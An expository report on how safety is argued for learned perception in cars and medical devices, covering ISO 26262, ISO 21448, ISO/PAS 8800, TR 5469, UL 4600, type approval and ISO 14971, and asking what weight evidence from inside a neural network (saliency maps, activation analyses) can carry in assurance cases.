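# Safety assurance for learned perception in cars and medical devices, and what evidence from inside the model can count for

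## Learned perception, assurance cases and the kinds of evidence

Learned perception is software that has learned from training examples how to turn sensor data or medical images into objects, labels or measurements. Cars use it to find pedestrians and read road signs, and medical devices use it to detect disease in scans. Mistakes in either setting can injure people, so someone must show that a product is acceptably safe before the manufacturer sells it. Standards bodies and regulators set out what that demonstration must include. The obvious method is to run the software on test images and count its errors. Researchers have also developed ways to examine the inside of the software's neural network, but it is unsettled how much weight assessors should give the findings.

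### From pixels to an output

Consider a classifier that scores chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. To a computer, the X-ray is a grid of brightness values. The first layer of the network slides a small filter over this grid, typically three pixels by three. At each position the filter multiplies the nine brightness values by nine numbers, called weights, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and replaces any negative total with zero:

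*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉ + *b*)

The result, *a*, is an activation. Suppose *b* is zero and the filter has −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. Over an evenly grey patch, the products cancel and the activation is 0. Where dark lung (brightness 10) on the left meets bright rib (brightness 200) on the right, the activation is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. This filter responds to vertical edges with the dark side on the left and the bright side on the right. A layer contains many filters, each with its own grid of activations, and the next layer applies its filters to those grids. Later activations therefore depend on larger areas of the image and on more complicated patterns. The last layer combines the remaining activations into a single score *z*, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A *z* of 2,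 for example, gives 0.88. The device flags the X-ray if this number exceeds a threshold that the manufacturer chose.

A pedestrian detector uses the same kind of layers on a larger input. One high-definition colour frame has 1920 × 1080 × 3 values, more than six million, so developers usually shrink or divide it first. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes object detection as two steps, drawing a box around each object and then labelling the contents of each box. An error in the first step can miss a pedestrian or put her in the wrong place, and an error in the second can label her as something else, such as a lamp post.

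Training software, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. It runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels (the loss), and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times.

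A model can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts the label in the training images, whether or not that feature has anything to do with the disease. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but not in general use. In the best-known medical example, from 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia model relied on hospital-specific artefacts in the X-rays instead of on the disease, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recounts. If one hospital treats more pneumonia patients than another and its X-rays carry a distinctive marker, the marker helps predict pneumonia as long as the images come from those two hospitals. Using the shortcut will therefore also raise the model's score on a test that uses further images from the same hospitals.

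### Why conventional software assurance fits badly

Carmakers already have a standard for safety-critical software, ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It is based on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Engineers start from a hazard, derive safety requirements, refine these into a specification for each piece of software, and check each piece against its specification by review and testing. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through every software process requirement in the standard to see which still made sense for machine learning, and identified two obstacles.

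One difficulty is the lack of a complete specification. No list of necessary and sufficient conditions covers everyone a driver would recognise as a pedestrian, such as a man in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume or someone half hidden behind a van. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules only partly capture such human categories, and that people also need examples. A training set does not replace a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, including ones nobody has met yet, while a training set is finite, may not be representative and may contain very few of the rare, dangerous cases.

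The other obstacle is that people cannot read the network. In handwritten code, a reviewer can find the line that triggers the brakes and compare it with the requirement, but a network has no such line, and a single weight means nothing on its own. Software engineering researcher Markus Borg wrote in Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel's *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not carry over directly. Safety engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Borg asked whether the trace for a network should end at the code that calls the machine-learning library, the architecture, the weights or particular training examples.

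Salay and Czarnecki also calculated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 remains usable under each obstacle. They gave each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, and averaged the weighted shares over the standard's four risk levels. Without a specification, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remains usable. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the shares are 26% for verification and 97% for testing. A pedestrian detector faces both obstacles, so at most the lower share remains usable in each case, which is 26% for verification and 52% for testing. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports an earlier count by Salay and others, in which about 40% of the standard's software safety methods did not apply to machine-learned models. These figures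 count methods and do not measure how many dangerous faults each method would have caught. They also predate the standard's second edition, published in December 2018.

Salay and Czarnecki note that a person who could follow the logic of a trained pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic even without a specification, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians. Better tools for reading networks might therefore restore some of the lost verification, though how much is uncertain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an aviation study, concedes that a full account of how a deep network computes its outputs is not yet possible.

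### The assurance case

When a checklist of methods no longer covers the product, the developer has to argue for its safety explicitly. An assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear industry and air traffic control used such cases long before machine learning, and some authors diagram them in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard graphical language.

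A very small case for the pedestrian detector, with invented figures, might run as follows:

- Claim: in daylight on city streets, the detector reports any pedestrian in the car's path within 40 metres in at least 95% of camera frames.
- Argument: the test frames represent those streets, so the detection rate in the test will hold in use.
- Evidence: on 20,000 labelled frames that the developers kept apart from training, the detector reported the pedestrian in 97%.
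- Assumption: the camera in the production car delivers images like those of the test camera.

The claim is deliberately narrow, since Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim holds only for a particular system, role and environment. They also show where a figure such as 95% might come from. For a stop-sign detector, they start with the number of signs a careful human driver would miss per 1,000 miles and allow for the camera filming each sign many times as the car approaches. They then work out how often the detector must succeed in a single frame, and from what distance, for the car to stop comfortably. In their example, it must succeed in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

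Writing the case out exposes its weak points. If the manufacturer moves the camera behind a tinted windscreen, the 97% is still true of the test, but the assumption fails and the claim loses its support. The argument line is weak for a different reason: the case gives no grounds yet for believing that the test frames represent the streets. Engineers can mark such a step as an assurance claim point, where a separate argument gives reasons for confidence in an assumption, an inference or an item of evidence.

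### Behavioural, internal and process evidence

There are three kinds of evidence about a learned system. Behavioural evidence comes from giving the model inputs and scoring its outputs. Internal evidence comes from the model's weights, activations or gradients. Process evidence consists of records of how people gathered the data and designed, trained and changed the model.

| Evidence | Pedestrian detector | Chest X-ray classifier |
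|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The share of pedestrians it misses in labelled frames of foggy streets | The share of pneumonia cases it catches at a hospital that supplied no training images |
| Internal | A test of whether its activations carry information about wheelchairs | A saliency map, which scores how much each region of the X-ray influenced the output |
| Process | A log of who labelled the frames and how they treated half-hidden people | A record of which hospitals and scanners supplied the images |

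The categories sort findings by where they come from, not by what they are about. A mathematical proof that small changes to an image cannot alter the label is about the model's behaviour, but it counts as internal evidence because it is derived from the weights.

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, propose that an assessor can judge whether evidence is sufficient only against the specific claim it addresses. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, similarly give each kind of evidence a different role. Records and checks from development justify a cautious first belief, such as a stated degree of confidence that the network fails on no more than one input in 10,000. Failure-free operation then gradually strengthens that belief. In their framework, verification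 results, such as a proof of stability around a given image, can support low-level claims but cannot establish by themselves that the whole system is safe.

More evidence does not always strengthen an assurance case, because the items may depend on one another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and similar machines, warns against pooling evidence without checking for this dependence. For example, if a test score and a set of saliency maps come from the same three hospitals' images, any gap in those images affects both.

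An outside assessor can repeat a behavioural test with a working copy of the product, but needs the model's weights to repeat an internal analysis, and companies guard those. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance in general, calls a safety claim fragile when an independent party cannot reproducibly check it or when the evidence does not justify the inference to the claim. A claim based on an internal finding that only the manufacturer can reproduce is fragile for the first reason, and a claim about the model's inner workings based on a good test score may be fragile for the second.

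### What "counting toward certification" can mean

*Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification in its strict sense as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates. A company can also make its own declaration that it conforms to a voluntary standard, perhaps because a customer's contract demands it. Neither certification nor self-declaration is the same as legal permission to sell.

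For cars, that permission depends on the country. In the European Union and many other markets, a government authority checks tests and documents to confirm that a type of vehicle meets the regulations. If it does, the authority grants type approval, and the manufacturer may sell cars of that type. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues no approvals, though it has run compliance tests since 1968. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the procedures in the standards govern its own testing, and that manufacturers need not design vehicles so that the agency can test them by those procedures. So no federal official has to read an assurance case before a new model goes on sale in the United States.

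Medical devices face more scrutiny before sale. In the European Union, all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, is mainly for the highest-risk devices.

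So an internal finding might help a supplier pass a customer's audit but have no bearing on the type approval of the car that contains the part. Its standing also depends on whether the relevant standard covers such evidence in normative text, which a company must satisfy to claim conformity, or in informative text, which offers guidance. If a normative clause said that the developer shall analyse the features the model uses, an auditor could refuse a company that had not done so. If an informative annex listed saliency maps among useful techniques, the company could ignore them without penalty. Even a normative clause binds only companies that have chosen the standard or whose customers or legislators require it. That applies to ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, as much as to older standards.

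### Three roles for internal evidence

Internal findings can enter this system in three ways. First, they can directly support a safety claim. Paterson and colleagues give an illustrative case in which a tool combines a model of fog with the network and proves that, for every image in the verification set, no fog below a certain density changes the label. The proof directly supports a claim about robustness to fog, but it covers only those images and that model of fog.

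They can also support confidence in other evidence. Suppose the X-ray classifier catches 94% of pneumonia cases in a test at two hospitals, and an analysis of its activations finds no sign that it responds to the hospitals' markers. The analysis gives a reason to expect that the 94% will hold at a third hospital, though it does not show that the classifier is accurate. It fits most naturally in the assurance case at an assurance claim point beside the test result.

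Engineers can also use the findings during development without presenting them to the assessor. If the analysis shows that the model responds to the markers, the team can cover them in the training images, retrain the model and repeat the test. The finished assurance case then needs to cite only the new test result.

The last of these uses is the easiest for a method to support. Finding one clear shortcut gives a team enough reason to go back to its data, even if the method often misses shortcuts. To argue that no shortcut exists, a developer must show that the method would have found one, which is much harder. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) cautions that saliency maps and similar explanations are approximations that can be inaccurate and misleading. Some work nevertheless uses explainability results as evidence in clinical safety cases, according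 to the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026).

Which of these roles do the rules for cars and medical devices require, allow or ignore? A rule requires a role if its binding text makes internal analysis mandatory for that purpose. It allows a role if it lists such analysis as an option or leaves the choice of evidence to the developer. If a rule ignores internal evidence, a manufacturer may still submit it, but the assessor has no stated basis for giving it credit.

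## Find out what the vehicle standards ask for

An engineer who wants a pedestrian detector accepted for a production car starts with the hazards of the whole vehicle. ISO 26262 covers hazards that come from faults, and ISO 21448 covers those that arise even when every part works as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to components that learned their behaviour from data. The engineer needs to know what each document requires, and whether a finding about the network's internals could satisfy any of those requirements.

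### ISO 26262 and the integrity levels

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory chip that corrupts a value or a programming mistake in the braking software. The engineer lists the ways a vehicle function could go wrong and rates each hazardous event on three scales, described in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, rated from E1 to E4, is the probability that the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where they can barely avoid it or cannot avoid it at all.

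Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. For ratings of at least S1, E1 and C1, the level in the standard's table depends only on the sum S + E + C. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower totals are labelled QM, for quality management, which means the company's normal quality processes are enough.

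Suppose a car drives itself through a city and fails to brake for a pedestrian. With ratings of S3, E4 and C3, the total is 10 and the level is D. If an attentive driver at the wheel would normally brake in time, controllability improves to C2 and the level drops to C. The hardware and software that implement the safety requirements inherit their level. A higher level requires more rigorous development methods. Salay and Czarnecki examined how well these methods fit machine learning.

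The ASIL sets how carefully a company must guard against faults, but it doesn't limit how many pedestrians a fault-free detector may miss. Under ISO 26262, a network that runs exactly as trained but misses a man in a wheelchair has not malfunctioned.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that case. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The hazards come from functional insufficiencies, meaning shortfalls in what the system can do, and from misuse that the manufacturer could foresee. An insufficiency usually causes harm only in combination with a triggering condition, such as low sun shining into the camera. The standard applies to functions that depend on sensors and algorithms for awareness of the surroundings, so it does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

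Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how the two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Their example is a feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads while remaining responsible for the car. Perception software decides whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly accepts a road, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car needs manual steering. They rated this event QM under ISO 26262, and many engineers would have ended their analysis there.

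The second analysis, under ISO 21448, found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2. On the ASIL table, that pair is rated QM only if exposure is E1 or E2, because E3 would bring the total to 7. Under ISO 21448, however, the developer has to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion even when exposure is low, because injury is possible and the driver cannot always prevent it. One common criterion is that the new function should be at least as safe as the system or competent human driver it replaces. Engineers then break the criterion down into measurable targets for simulation, test tracks and public roads.

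Abbaspour and colleagues drew a tree of possible causes to find out how the software could accept the wrong road. They traced the hazard to a latent learning problem, a flaw in what the network had learned that had not yet become apparent. They assumed for the sake of the example that the risk was too high, and added a requirement that the car use diverse sensing to confirm it is on a permitted road. This requirement addresses a flaw inside the network with a check outside it. Analyzing the network's internals might have exposed the learning problem earlier, but the team could complete the steps of ISO 21448 without doing so.

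The standard gives some guidance on learned components in Annex D.2, which covers the implications for machine learning. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists this annex among the documents that carmakers should know, and the committee behind ISO/PAS 8800 used it as one of its starting points.

### ISO/PAS 8800 clause by clause

The specification appeared in December 2024. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) represents less consensus than a full International Standard, and ISO uses the form to get a document into use quickly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument specific to each project. Its introduction explains that AI has too many applications, and the state of the art changes too fast, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document therefore sets no universal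 pass mark, such as a percentage of pedestrians that every detector must find.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, because engineers have already done that work at vehicle level under the other standards. They start with a safety requirement that the car can meet only if the trained model behaves well enough. Clauses 7 to 15 each set out objectives, prerequisites, general requirements and work products, which are the documents that the team must produce and an assessor can inspect.

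Clause 8 covers the assurance argument's context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and the evaluation of the finished argument. In the small case for the pedestrian detector, the 95% detection rate is a numerical target, while the reasons for thinking that the test frames represent city streets are qualitative. Annex B of the specification contains a longer example argument.

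Clause 9 turns the vehicle-level requirement into requirements on the AI system. Its subsections cover defining the input space, restricting insufficient outputs, and choosing metrics and thresholds. An engineer might start from "the car shall brake for pedestrians in its path" and arrive at a minimum detection rate at 40 metres, with separate figures for rain and darkness. The wording of these requirements affects how internal evidence can be used later. Suppose the team requires the detector to find pedestrians away from zebra crossings as reliably as on them. A test can check this. But if the team requires that the detector not use the crossing's stripes to recognise pedestrians, a good test score isn't enough, because the requirement is about the features inside the model.

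Clause 10 covers selecting the architecture and development measures, with examples, and Annex G gives further measures. Clause 11, on data, is about fifteen pages long, the same as the clause on requirements. It covers the dataset life cycle from safety analysis through requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. Much of what a developer produces here is process evidence, such as a record of why the team gathered extra images of children beside parked vans and who checked the labels.

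Clause 12 covers verification and validation. Engineers test the AI component, integrate it into the larger system, decide what to test virtually and what physically, and evaluate its safety-related performance. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies the framework to an object detector. Clause 13 covers safety analysis, including analysis based on test results. If the detector keeps missing children beside vans, the team has to look for causes, and examining its activations could help show whether it lacked training examples or relies on the wrong feature.

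Clause 14 covers safety work during operation, including field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and the retraining, renewed validation and re-approval of a model. Retraining changes the weights, so a team that relies on findings about the model's internals must be able to repeat the analysis for each update.

Clause 15 deals with confidence in development frameworks and software tools. This matters for internal evidence because a bug in an analysis tool could make a faulty model look safe. However, ISO states in the scope that the specification gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI methods. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to examine the first, is such a tool. A manufacturer who based a safety claim on one would have to build most of the case for trusting it without help from the specification.

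### Internal evidence in ISO/PAS 8800

The clearest references to a network's internals are in the ISO draft dated 6 August 2024, whose Annex G has three headings about them: "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". Latent features are quantities the network computes between its input and its output. They are interpretable if a person can say what they represent, such as the presence of a wheel.

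In the draft, all three appear under "Training safety measures", beside entries on tuning the training settings and enlarging the dataset. That placement fits using internal findings during development better than using them as proof for an assessor. The entries are also short. The sections on saliency maps, interpretable latent features and data augmentation all start on the same page, according to the draft's contents list. So little text is unlikely to give a developer a way to test whether a saliency map is good enough for a safety claim.

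The published specification still has an informative Annex G called "Architectural and development measures for AI systems". It is about fifteen pages long, compared with about sixteen in the draft four months earlier, so the three entries may well have survived. The published contents list gives only the annex title, though, so the headings can safely be attributed only to the draft. This matters little for a claim of conformity, because the annex is informative in both versions.

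*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) gives an outside reading of ISO/PAS 8800 that is inconsistent on explainability. The text says ISO/PAS 8800 directly addresses the lack of explainability in neural networks, but the comparison table leaves the explainability column blank for it. The paper reports that the document's model-related safety properties are robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. A developer can measure most of these from the model's outputs.

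The binding text is unlikely to contain a "shall" that only internal evidence could meet. No heading in the normative clauses mentions explainability, features or activations. The introduction rules out detailed process requirements, which would include a compulsory saliency analysis. The scope disclaims attention to the details of specific methods, such as deep neural networks, and describes the danger in terms of what AI elements put out, listing insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Prescribing one way of looking inside a network would be a marked exception to this approach.

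### The absence of unintended functionality

A better candidate comes from the software part of ISO 26262, which calls for verification to give confidence that a piece of software has no unintended functionality. In handwritten code, the unintended function might be a leftover maintenance routine that releases the brakes when it receives a certain message. A reviewer can find it by reading the code, and a coverage tool can show that the tests never ran those lines. Annexes C and F of ISO/PAS 8800 address how such rules carry over to neural networks and what counts as a software unit in a network.

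The nearest equivalent in a trained network is a shortcut. For example, a pedestrian detector might learn that an upright shape next to zebra stripes is probably a person. Nobody wrote a requirement for stripes, but the network has a function that responds to them. That function helps on most test images but fails when someone crosses between parked cars, where there are no stripes.

A team can look for this without examining the network's internals. It can erase the stripes from images and see whether the detection rate falls, or compare results on and away from crossings. It can also use its records to show that the training set contained many people far from any crossing. Because the requirement is for confidence, not proof, an assessor could accept this combination of behavioural and process evidence.

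Each of these tests began with a suspicion about stripes. If the network had learned to use the shadow under a person's feet, the team might never have thought of removing shadows. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical adoption of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains why ordinary test design gives little help. Engineers normally plan one set of tests from the structure of the problem and another from the structure of the program. In conventional software the two structures correspond to some degree, because the programmer wrote a routine for each part of the problem. Most data-driven models lack that correspondence, so testing each requirement does not reveal every function the model has learned.

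This is the strongest case for internal evidence under the vehicle standards. A method that lists the features a network uses could reveal that the network relies on the shadow before anyone suspected so. But the requirement can be met without such a method, and an assessor would first want to see the method detect unwanted features that someone had deliberately planted in a comparable network.

A company can also give explainability more weight in its own hazard analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues did so in an ISO 26262-style exercise, where they treated the inability to validate or debug a model as a source of hidden failures. Their goal was for engineers to be able to monitor and trace perception failures, and they proposed measures including explanation methods and logging. A manufacturer that adopts this goal has to produce evidence that it meets it, although good logs might supply part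 of that evidence without any analysis of activations.

### TR 5469: usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI in every industry. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It is a companion to IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 descends. It sorts uses of AI along two axes. The first is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The car examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

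| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The pedestrian detector triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool helps to write the braking software |
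| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions possible | An AI tool proposes test scenes to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A network plans smoother driving, so the car needs emergency braking less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A voice assistant on an isolated computer |

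The second axis is the technology class, which depends on how far engineers can assure the technology. Class I contains AI that they can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce risk as far as necessary. For Class III, no suitable set of properties and methods is known. One component may contain elements from different classes. For example, engineers can review the library code that runs a neural network as Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

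The classification matters most for levels A1 to C, where Class III technology has no known route to sufficient safety. At level D, the usual separation measures suffice for any class. The pedestrian detector is at level A1, so its developer has to show that the additional methods move it out of Class III. ISO/PAS 8800 does not use the labels, but its introduction relates its guidance to levels A1, A2 and C, and it cites AI for which ISO 26262 alone suffices as an example of Class I.

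TR 5469 describes two ways to verify a model that has learned from data. The first is to analyse the model until engineers can explain its expected behaviour in terms people understand. This is generally harder, but the potential gain is large. If engineers could explain the behaviour completely, they could in theory treat the model as Class I. The second is to judge safety indirectly, from how the team built the system and the data and tests it used. Most of TR 5469's advice on verification concerns the second way.

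That advice starts from the hazard analysis. The test data should include every safety-relevant scenario, cover the reasonable variations of each, and be large and diverse enough. The model's results should also remain stable when an input changes in ways a person would regard as unimportant. TR 5469 lists explanation methods only for this last criterion, as one of several options, including checks for overfitting and deliberately altered inputs.

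Verification is harder still because the safety measures in a trained model cannot be isolated from one another. In conventional software, engineers usually design protections against different risks so that they do not interfere, and can then test each one separately. In a network, adding images to improve the detection of cyclists may alter the detection of wheelchairs. The team cannot tell from the images or their labels whether this has happened, so it must repeat its earlier tests. Comparing the network's internals before and after the change could indicate where to look first.

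### What TR 5469 expects of an explanation

Clause 8.3 of the report distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means that appropriate information about a system's internal processes is available to the people who need it. Explainability means that the system can express the important factors behind its results in a way that people understand. A company could publish every weight of the pedestrian detector, and an assessor could still be unable to explain why it missed a child. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, systems can often reach a desirable level of explainability without a high level of transparency, which is useful when a supplier will not disclose its full model.

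The clause offers four considerations for judging a system on these points:

- whether sufficient information about it is available
- whether the intended recipient can understand that information, directly or indirectly
- whether the system consistently delivers correct, complete and reproducible results
- whether what it delivers is adequate for the confidence required

The third is the hardest to meet. A system may give a clear, coherent account of its decision that is inaccurate or incomplete. For example, a saliency map may highlight a pedestrian's legs and look convincing even though the network would give the same answer with the legs painted out. Someone has to compare the account with what the network computes, and the report contains no numerical threshold for that comparison.

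Clause 8.3 also notes that more explainable models sometimes make worse decisions, because keeping the explanation to a reasonable size limits how much information the model can contain. For models that can't be fully explained, the report describes a methodical, documented evaluation of interpretability, which helps a team compare candidate models and investigate failures.

The report addresses internal evidence most directly in a separate clause on explainable AI. The clause describes heat maps of a network's internal nodes as useful for understanding particular decisions, especially when the system doesn't behave as its developers intended. But understanding the middle layers of a deep network is not enough on its own to justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate that understanding. For example, researchers might find a group of activations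 in the sixth layer that responds reliably to people. Later layers might not use that signal in the dark, or a second signal might override it, so the car could fail to brake even though the finding was correct.

The objection applies to partial explanations offered on their own. A developer could still combine the finding with tests of the output, or trace the signal through the remaining layers. Of the three roles for internal evidence, TR 5469 supports its use in development and investigation and allows it as supporting evidence. It accepts internal evidence as the main ground for a safety claim only if the explanation is far more complete than current methods can provide for a deep network.

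### TS 22440 and TS 6254

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is to succeed TR 5469 as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Its three planned parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. The third was still in committee in spring 2026, and the comment period on its draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April. Companies cannot yet claim conformity with the complete series. If the requirements part turned the considerations in Clause 8.3 into obligations, explanations would have a formal status that they lack in TR 5469.

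ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 describes the objectives that various groups may have for explanations of machine-learning models, and methods that can serve those objectives over a system's life. A safety engineer can use it to name a method and to specify who needs an explanation and why. Because the document covers AI in general, it does not show how a good explanation supports the claim that a car is acceptably safe, and the engineer still has to make that argument in the assurance case.

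### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

Companies that build cars without a human driver are likely to encounter two more documents. One is UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that centres on the safety case. Pavlitska and colleagues note that it identifies problems specific to neural networks, including their vulnerability to deliberately altered inputs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. In their table comparing nine standards and laws, it is the only one that covers all five limitations they consider: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. However, the table's entry for ISO/PAS 8800 is contradictory, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison.

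A standard that requires justification but doesn't specify the type of evidence allows developers to use findings from inside the model. A developer who claims that the detector does not rely on shadows may cite a test with edited images, an analysis of activations or both. The developer has to explain why the evidence supports the claim and what could make it wrong. An analysis of activations needs more explanation, because assessors have less experience of how such methods fail.

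ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole, and it is one of the standards under which engineers do the vehicle-level hazard analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. Its Annex B covers safety and cybersecurity for AI. ISO describes the annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so engineers can expect the same framework with more specific examples. The two committees aligned their concepts while drafting the two documents, and TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 came out.

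### The next edition of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO has already marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. The committee's first attempt at a second part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, was abandoned on 16 March 2026, according to the project record. It would have been another PAS, subtitled "General requirements", with a scope copied from the existing document.

On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two new projects, this time for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the vocabulary and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set general requirements that apply to any AI technology or application, together with a safety life cycle. The committee therefore still seems interested in setting requirements, but through a series of standards rather than the quick specification abandoned in March.

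The new Part 2 is an unlikely place for rules about a network's internals, because it applies to every AI technology and so can hardly require the analysis of activations. The committee expects later parts to set more detailed requirements for particular methods, including machine learning. If the series ever makes internal evidence mandatory, the requirement would most naturally appear in one of those parts. Both registered projects are at the beginning of a process that usually takes several years.

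The same working group began two supporting technical reports on 2 June 2026. Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists them in its project notices *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Technical reports set no requirements, but the one on metrics could still matter for internal evidence. The automotive industry currently has no agreed measure of the quality of a concept probe or a saliency map, and a published metric would at least give assessors and those they assess a common starting point.

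### Type approval and self-certification

Legal permission to sell a car is a separate matter. Many countries base their type approval on regulations from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body. Under a 1958 agreement, participating countries recognise one another's approvals. A second agreement, from 1998, produces global technical regulations that each country then has to put into its own law. It accommodates countries without type approval, such as the United States.

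WP.29 has prepared rules for automated driving systems under both agreements and scheduled the vote for June 2026. The draft rules combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with an assessment of its safety case, physical tests and reports from vehicles in service. A manufacturer can present findings from inside the model in its safety case, and officials or their technical experts then have to decide how much weight to give them. Without a rule for weighing them, authorities in two countries could judge the same saliency map differently.

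A separate WP.29 working group is considering AI in vehicles more generally, and will produce a reference document, not a regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of a July proposal, shows that members were still discussing which uses of AI in regulated safety systems the document should cover, and whether to organise it by individual risks or by concepts that recur in international standards. The group next meets in Tokyo on 26 and 27 October 2026, and its proposed schedule runs to the WP.29 session of June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Approval authorities are unlikely to get detailed advice on internal evidence from the group before June 2027.

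Under American self-certification, an analysis of the detector's activations may persuade the company's own safety board or a carmaker that buys the component, but NHTSA gives no credit for it before sale. The agency can investigate defects in cars already on the road and order recalls, so the first federal official to read the analysis may be an investigator asking why the detector missed someone.

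## Find out what the medical device rules ask for

The maker of a chest X-ray classifier has to show its evidence to an outside reviewer before the first sale. The reviewer works for the FDA in the United States and for a notified body in the European Union. Both expect to see how the maker managed risk, and device companies generally manage it under the same international standard, ISO 14971.

### ISO 14971 and its guidance on machine learning

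ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The manufacturer describes the intended use, lists the hazards, and works out how each could lead to an injury. It then estimates each risk and compares it with its own acceptance criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should prefer a safer design, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and instructions. It checks that each measure is in place and works, judges the overall remaining risk, and updates the risk management file with experience from devices in use.

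A calculation with invented figures shows how the classifier's miss rate affects the risk to patients. Suppose 5% of X-rayed patients have pneumonia, the classifier misses 6% of those cases, and one missed case in ten leads to serious harm because no doctor catches the error. The probability of serious harm per patient is 0.05 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. Now suppose the classifier relies on a marker in one hospital's X-rays and misses 20% of cases at a second hospital that doesn't use the marker. The risk at the second hospital is 10 in 10,000, more than three times the manufacturer's estimate. An internal analysis that found the shortcut would correct the estimate, but so would a test at the second hospital.

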